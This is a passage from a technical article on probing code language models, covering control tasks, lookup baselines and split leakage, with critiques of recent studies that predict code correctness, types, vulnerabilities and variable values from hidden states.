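This can reveal information that a simple subtraction hides. Suppose a lookup baseline labels 90 of 100 tokens correctly and misses ten that depend on context. A probe on a middle layer gets those ten right but misses ten others, because the layer no longer identifies them clearly. Both score 90%, so the difference is zero, but a probe with both inputs could get all 100 right.

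On deterministic tokens that the baseline identifies perfectly, a positive result would mean only that the label is easier for the probe to extract from R than from B. For other tokens, the result also depends on the choice of baseline. If B is only an ID number for each form, R can still help with new names by providing information about their spelling. The starting vector already contains much of this information, so it is usually the stricter baseline. Even with that baseline, R might add only the identity of the previous token, not the structure of the program.

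Giving a probe more inputs can also make it less accurate if there is too little training data. In the token-tagging experiment, for example, some probes did better on a single layer than on all thirteen. A result of zero could therefore mean the probe failed to learn, not that the representation added nothing.

### Controls for a particular shortcut

When researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can design a control task around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this for a vector's position in a chain of reasoning. On LLaMA, the probes had an average AUC of 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with random labels for each position, and 0.552 with the real labels shuffled within each position. Position could therefore help the probes only a little on the real task, and it would have seemed more important if the random labels had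 been the only control.

The controls also showed that one probe had found nothing about its task. The Qwen probe scored 0.524 on judging causes, less than the 0.545 it reached on random position labels.

The shuffling method could easily be adapted to code. The researcher would shuffle the real labels among all occurrences of the same token form, separately in the training and test sets, instead of giving each form a random label. If `count` is a variable in 90% of its occurrences, it would still be labelled a variable in 90% of them after shuffling, but its context would no longer show which ones.

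A deterministic token such as `=` has the same label at every occurrence, so shuffling changes nothing. On a task with only deterministic tokens, the real and control data would be identical, and the probe would get no credit for looking labels up. An ordinary control task does give it some credit, as in the two-line Python example. However, names that occur only once would also keep their real labels, so the control works best on forms that occur many times.

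### All the checks on one task

In Troshin and Chirkova's syntax-tree task, a probe chooses among the most common paths to a token. The table lists what each check could show about a high score on this task, as an example of how the checks fit together.

| Check | Result that suggests memorisation | Result that suggests something more |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe learns a random path for each form almost as well as the real paths | Random paths are much harder, though the real ones may just be easier to memorise |
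| Lookup baseline | The most frequent path for each subtoken does as well as the probe | The probe does better, so it uses context or similarities between tokens |
| Form-disjoint split | Accuracy falls close to the majority-class baseline | Accuracy stays high on new forms, perhaps because of shared subtokens |
| Seen and unseen words | The probe is more accurate on seen names | Accuracy is equal, but this covers only rarer names |
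| Random weights | Random layers on trained starting vectors do as well as trained layers | Trained layers do better, so training made paths or tokens easier to recognise |
| Description length | A middle layer needs as many bits as the starting vectors | It needs fewer bits, so the path is easier to learn from that layer |
| Conditional probing | Adding the vector to the token's identity doesn't help | It helps, so the vector contains something about the context |
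| Shuffling within each form | The probe does as well on shuffled paths as on real ones | It does better on the real paths, so it distinguishes occurrences of the same token |

A probe could pass all of these checks by using a token's position in the text. Troshin and Chirkova's data were Java methods, and the most common paths probably belong to parts that nearly every method has, such as the return type and name. These parts come near the start, in a fairly fixed order. A probe can get position from a model's vectors, and two occurrences of the same token at different positions will often have different paths.

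To test for this, the researcher could shuffle the paths only among occurrences of the same form at the same position. In `public int size()`, the second token is the return type and the third is the method's name. Adding `static` after `public` moves both one place along, so in a larger collection of methods the same name will sometimes occur at the same position with different paths. If the probe predicts the real paths better than the shuffled ones, it must be using something in the program besides the token's form and position, perhaps just the presence of `static`. That would still be more than memorisation, since a parser has to take account of `static` too.

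## When probes of whole programs recognise the problem

Recent studies mostly probe language models for a property of a whole program or prompt, such as whether the code will pass its tests or has a security flaw. The probe usually gets one vector per program, and hardly any program occurs twice, so memorising a label for each token form no longer helps much. But programs come in groups, such as attempts at the same benchmark problem or files in a repository by the same few authors. If the programs in a group tend to share a label, a probe can learn to recognise the group and recall its label.

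Prompt length can leak labels even without groups. If long prompts tend to describe hard problems, a probe can predict failure on a problem it has never seen just by estimating the prompt's length.

### How a random split leaks

The usual remedy is to assign programs to the training or test set in groups rather than one at a time. A split by problem puts all attempts at a problem in the same set, as Silva and colleagues did with their coding agents' runs. A split by project keeps all the code from a repository together, which also keeps most of each author's work together. A split by pair keeps two versions of an item together, such as a function before and after a security fix.

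Suppose a language model makes ten attempts at each of four problems:

| Problem | Attempts that pass | Attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 9 |

A random split puts eight attempts at each problem in the training set and two in the test set. Whichever eight are chosen, a probe that only recognises problems will learn "pass" for A and B and "fail" for C and D. On average it will label 85% of the test attempts correctly, although it can't distinguish a good program from a bad one. If A and C are in the training set and B and D are in the test set, the probe has no stored label for either test problem. It can only give the more common label in training, "pass", which is right for 9 of the 20 test attempts, or 45%.

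A control task can measure this kind of memorisation too. The researcher gives every attempt at a problem the same random label and keeps the random split. Any accuracy above chance must then come from recognising problems.

A probe can still use difficulty when the data is split by problem. If the vectors encode how hard a new problem is, the probe can rank attempts at A above attempts at D without having seen either problem before. In this example, scoring every attempt by its problem's pass rate gives an AUC of 0.875 over all problems, but only 0.5 among attempts at the same problem, because their scores are all equal. An AUC calculated over all problems together can therefore be high even if the probe has learned nothing about individual programs.

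### Predicting correctness before the code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model wrote any of it. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, attempted 444 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench once each and passed 178. A linear probe given the vector at the last token of the prompt reached an average AUC of 0.881 over 50 random splits, with the layer chosen using only the training data. Because the model attempted each problem only once, no problem could appear in both the training and test data.

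Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so Di Cicco corrected for it. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the vector, he fitted a straight line to the training data that predicted the number from the prompt's length in tokens, n. He then subtracted the prediction:

h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (αⱼ + βⱼn).

A probe on the corrected vectors reached 0.842. The correction removes only linear relationships with length, so some information about length may remain. But Di Cicco trained three non-linear models on length alone and none beat 0.657, so length can't explain most of the probe's success. The correction may even remove too much, because if longer prompts describe harder tasks, it also removes some information about difficulty.

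Task difficulty is the more serious alternative explanation. The model computes this vector from the prompt alone, so ten attempts at one task would all have the same vector, whether they passed or failed. The probe therefore can't detect anything about a particular program. At best, it estimates the model's chance of success on the task. That estimate could reflect whether the model can find the right algorithm, but it could also reflect cruder clues, such as the style of the website the task came from. Di Cicco also capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be unfinished programs, which a probe could predict by estimating how long a solution needs to be.

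LiveCodeBench rates its tasks as easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco doesn't compare the probe with a predictor that uses only this rating. Figures in Klassert (2026), *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, suggest that it would be fairly strong. Klassert had four open-weight models each write ten responses to 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks. In one data set of programs by Qwen3-Coder, 11% of the faulty programs were for easy tasks and 42% for hard ones, while the shares for correct programs work out at about 53% and 9%. Ranking these programs by difficulty rating alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. The faulty programs in that data set are only those that another model managed to repair, so the rating might do even better on the full set. Di Cicco probed a different model, so 0.77 can't simply be subtracted from the probe's AUC, but it is a much stricter baseline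 than 0.657.

Klassert's own probes estimate whether a finished response is correct, mostly from the vector at a single token. He split the problems 60-20-20, keeping all ten responses to a problem together so that similar programs couldn't leak from training to test. The best results on LiveCodeBench were an AUC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.96. Vectors from the end of a response can differ between attempts at the same problem, so these probes could in principle detect a mistake in a particular program. The AUC among attempts at the same problem would show how well they did this.

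The F1 score also needs a baseline. Klassert left out responses that contained no program, which removed about half of those from NVIDIA's Nemotron model. Of the remaining Nemotron programs, 87.5% were correct, so a probe that always answered "correct" would get an F1 of 0.93. On Qwen3-Coder's programs, the same probe would get only 0.74.

He also tested whether the probes could find the faulty lines in programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the probe's top three choices included at least one faulty line in 81% of programs. Random choices would often succeed too, at least for Qwen3-Coder, where about 42% of the lines in the faulty programs counted as faulty.

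Klassert reports that probes could transfer to other kinds of tasks but often did worse on them, particularly on realistic software projects. Another possible shortcut is for a probe to predict success by detecting that a task is familiar to the model. Klassert acknowledges that the models may have been trained on some of the LiveCodeBench tasks he used, because the models came out after the tasks. Splitting the data by problem wouldn't prevent this shortcut, because a probe could detect the model's familiarity even with tasks that were not in the probe's own training data.

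### Pairs with opposite labels

Leakage can also lower a score. In a study outside programming, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a passage contradicted what a language model had learned in training. Each example had two versions, one with a contradiction and one without. When Yen split the versions at random, held-out accuracy at the eighth layer was 0.244, far worse than guessing. Keeping both versions of each example on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56.

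Under the random split, many test items had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that recognises the example and recalls the label of its near-copy will be wrong. If a share f of the test items have their partner in training, and the probe guesses on the rest, its accuracy will be

(1 − f) / 2.

With f = 0.8, that is only 10%. Yen's probe scored higher than this pure memoriser but clearly made the same kind of error. Leakage therefore raises or lowers a score depending on whether the members of a group tend to have the same label. In either case, as Yen points out, held-out accuracy becomes a poor way to choose a layer.

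Security data often come in such pairs. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied C code before and after programmers fixed a vulnerability. They probed eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, mainly on 1,618 pairs, and kept both members of a pair on the same side of the train-test split. Linear probes could barely tell vulnerable code from patched code, with a peak AUC of 0.648, and a small non-linear probe did no better. The choice of split changed the score by 0.055 when the probe used the last token's vector, and by 0.016 when it used the average over all tokens. Keeping pairs together apparently raised the score, as in Yen's study.

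Comparing the two members of a pair worked much better. Melo and colleagues subtracted the average patched vector from the average vulnerable vector to get a direction. In 87–88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the patched one.

These two results are compatible if functions differ far more from each other than a function differs from its patched version. Suppose the vulnerable and patched versions of one function score 5.2 and 5.0 along the direction, while those of another score 1.2 and 1.0. The order is right within both pairs, but no threshold separates vulnerable from patched code, because the first function scores higher after its fix than the second did before. With n pairs spaced like this, the AUC is

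(n + 1) / (2n),

which is 0.75 for two pairs and approaches 0.5 as n grows.

The result does not justify Melo and colleagues' conclusion that the models encode vulnerability as a relation between pieces of code rather than as a category. A model computes each vector from one version of the code, without access to the other. The researchers make the comparison when they subtract one vector from the other, which cancels what the two versions have in common and would make any small but consistent effect easier to detect.

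The direction may also reflect something other than vulnerability. The patched version is always the later one, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may partly capture what code changes have in common. A direction computed from memory errors still ordered about 80% of the pairs with resource leaks correctly, which could be because the two kinds of vulnerability have something in common or because their patches do. Vulnerable versions were also 20% longer on average. After removing the effect of length, the AUC on single pieces of code was about 0.64 to 0.66. Guessing that the longer version is the vulnerable one would be a simple baseline for the paired result.

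Random directions would provide another baseline. Melo and colleagues compare their 87–88% with a chance level of 50%, but a single random direction can score far from 50% if the pairs differ systematically. In one of Yen's comparisons, the middle 95% of random directions had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91.

One advantage of paired data is that recognising the project doesn't help a probe, because every project contributes as many vulnerable versions as patched ones. Recognising the project can help with another task in the same study, in which probes distinguished types of vulnerability, such as buffer overflows and injection attacks, with a median AUC of 0.877. Programs that decode video and programs that query databases are likely to have different flaws, so a probe could often guess the type from what the program is for. Melo and colleagues describe no split by project for this task. The difference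 they report between well-encoded types and poorly encoded vulnerability may therefore arise partly because only the type task allows this shortcut.

### Thousands of versions of one prompt

Near-copies were even more numerous in Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. Sternfeld and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether code works and whether it is secure. They changed one token of a prompt at a time, in 18 ways, and had three code models write a program from each version. A single typo sometimes made a model leave out a security check. The prompts averaged between 100 and 146 tokens, depending on the model and programming language, so each had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions.

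For each task, Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict from the prompt's last vector whether the code would be both working and secure. They held out 20% of the versions for testing. The probe can't use differences in difficulty between tasks, because every example has the same task. But on average, more than 14 of the 18 changes to each token would be in the training set. If changing a certain word nearly always breaks the code, a probe can learn to recognise changes to that word. Sternfeld and colleagues found such words, although at most positions only a few of the 18 changes affected security. Putting all changes to the same token in either the training set or the test set would remove this shortcut.

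The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as a missing check on a file path, and 0.674 for unsafe defaults, such as a weak encryption setting. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the vector at the end of the prompt already reflects the overall structure of the program, while single settings depend on later steps. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise if flaws in handling input depend more on which word changed. The grouping also calls for some caution, because the researchers sorted the flaws by hand and describe the groups by where the high and low scores clustered.

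### Changing the language and the names

Researchers can also change the surface of the code between training and testing. For *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) generated 90,000 small programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. They chose the names and values at random for each version. Every program had a gap in a function call, and only one of two available functions accepted the argument. A linear probe had to predict the argument's data type from the vector at the gap, choosing from eight types such as whole number, text or list of text. In a second task, it had to predict the type of the call's result.

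They report selectivity, but their control task gives every example its own random label, so control accuracy stays at chance. Selectivity here is therefore just accuracy minus 12.5 points, with a maximum of 87.5. The table shows some of the results for argument types. In the last column, the test programs use misleading names, such as `var_str` for a number.

| Model | Training code | Test code | Selectivity, random names | Selectivity, misleading names |
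|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | Java | Java | 87 | 71 |
| SantaCoder | Java | Python, no annotations | 64 | 53 |
| SantaCoder | Python, no annotations | Python, no annotations | 85 | 76 |
| SantaCoder | Python, no annotations | Java | 73 | 53 |
| CodeLlama | Java | Java | 87 | 74 |
| CodeLlama | Java | Python, no annotations | 73 | 39 |
| CodeLlama | Python, no annotations | Python, no annotations | 84 | 61 |
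| CodeLlama | Python, no annotations | Java | 47 | 28 |

The probes transferred between languages, so they can't have depended only on words specific to one language. They may still have used notation that the languages share, such as the digits in `n = 666` or the quotation marks around text. Lists are a better test, because `["a", "b"]` in Python becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java.

Because the names in the training programs were random, the probe could not have learned that `str` in a name goes with text. The drop in accuracy on misleading names therefore suggests that the names affected the model's vectors, although names of this form were also new to the probe.

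The second task shows how a probe can learn a shortcut that exists in only one language. On CodeLlama, a probe trained on Java had a selectivity of 91 for result types in Java but only 4 in Python without annotations. In Java, the line with the gap starts with the result type, as in `int y =`, and the probe may have learned to read it from there. A probe trained on Python without annotations, which lacks this clue, had a selectivity of 44 in Python and 45 in Java. These scores are lower, but they are better evidence that the vectors contain a type that the code doesn't state.

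Every Python program has a Java counterpart with the same types, and a split by problem would keep each pair in the same fold. Gorgone and Carcassi describe four-fold cross-validation but don't say whether it keeps pairs together. If it doesn't, a probe could be tested on a program whose counterpart was in its training data. The random names and values would make this leak harder to exploit, though the structure of the program stays the same.

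### Comparing models when every problem is on both sides

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, used a probe to test whether their training method made a model's vectors contain more information about what happens when code runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning for code rewards a model when its program passes the tests. CodeRL+ also rewards the model for predicting the final values of variables in its own failed programs. Jiang and colleagues compared the original model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with versions trained with CodeRL+ and with an ordinary method, GRPO.

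The probe data came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests. Jiang and colleagues turned each problem into several prompts, each with one example of an input and its output. Each model wrote a program for every prompt. The researchers ran each program on its example input and recorded the final value of every numerical variable. A linear probe then predicted this value from the vector at the variable's last occurrence. At every layer, the probe's average squared error was lowest for the model trained with CodeRL+.

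However, Jiang and colleagues divided the prompts 80-20 within each problem, so essentially every problem appears in both the training and test sets. A model will often write nearly the same program for several versions of one prompt. The probe can then recognise a variable and predict the value it usually had in training, without any information about the current run. The scaling also depends on this overlap, because they rescaled each problem's values to lie between −1 and 1 using the smallest and largest values for that problem in the training data. A problem that occurred only in the test set would have no such range, so a split by problem would require a different scaling method.

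The paper describes feeding the generated code back into the model but doesn't mention the prompt. If the model received only the code, it had no access to the example input. The same program run on two inputs would then have identical vectors, and the probe could at best predict an average value.

All three models have the same leak, but the comparison is still unfair because each probe used programs written by its own model. If training with CodeRL+ makes a model write more uniform code, the variables will be easier to recognise and their usual values easier to predict. Training can also make problems easier to recognise from the vectors, as it did for words in GPT-2. The comparison therefore shows that a linear probe predicts variable values better for the CodeRL+ model on its own programs, but not that the model's vectors follow the execution more closely.

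A better comparison would give all three models the same programs and inputs. It would also include a baseline that predicts each variable's average value in the training data for that problem. The share of the error that the probe removes is

1 − (probe's squared error / baseline's squared error).

If this were near zero for all three models, the probe would have learned little beyond typical values. If it were clearly higher for CodeRL+, the claim would be much stronger. The claim also has support from a test that doesn't use a probe. When the models predicted what a program returns, accuracy was 60.8% for the original model, 66.0% with GRPO and 85.0% with CodeRL+, although the CodeRL+ model had trained on a very similar task.

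### Prediction and interpretation as different aims

A developer who wants a warning that generated code may be wrong doesn't need to know why the probe works. Di Cicco's uncorrected probe is better for this purpose than the corrected one, because prompt length is a legitimate clue as long as it also predicts errors where developers use the probe.

The split should therefore match how the probe will be used. Suppose a programming course sets the same exercises every year, and a probe flags answers that are probably wrong. New answers will be to old exercises, so recognising the exercise is useful and a random split gives a fair estimate. A company that checks new code in its own repositories could train on older code and test on newer code from the same projects. If it sells the tool to other companies, it needs a split by project. Sternfeld and colleagues' probes would need a test on new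 tasks before anyone could rely on them to catch insecure code in advance, since each probe has been used only on versions of one prompt.

A task's difficulty can help decide which tasks a human programmer should check, but it can't help choose the best of ten attempts at the same task, where only the AUC among those attempts matters. Klassert describes a similar trade-off in an earlier study by Ribeiro and colleagues, where probes fitted closely to one data set were more accurate on it because they exploited its peculiarities, but became unreliable on other data.

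If a probe meant for interpretation relies on length, it is wrong to explain the probe's accuracy by saying that the model represents whether its code will be correct, even if length predicts correctness everywhere. The researcher has to break the link between the shortcut and the label, for instance by comparing attempts at the same problem or prompts of equal length. Even then, the probe would not show whether the model uses the information.

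Melo and colleagues suggest using their direction in code review, where every proposed change has a version before and a version after. It wouldn't matter there if the direction responded to typical features of security fixes rather than to danger itself. But every pair in their data contains one vulnerable version and one patched version, whereas most changes in ordinary code review neither fix nor introduce a vulnerability. The direction would still rank one version of each change as riskier, so its 87–88% accuracy on security fixes doesn't show how many of its warnings would be false in code review.
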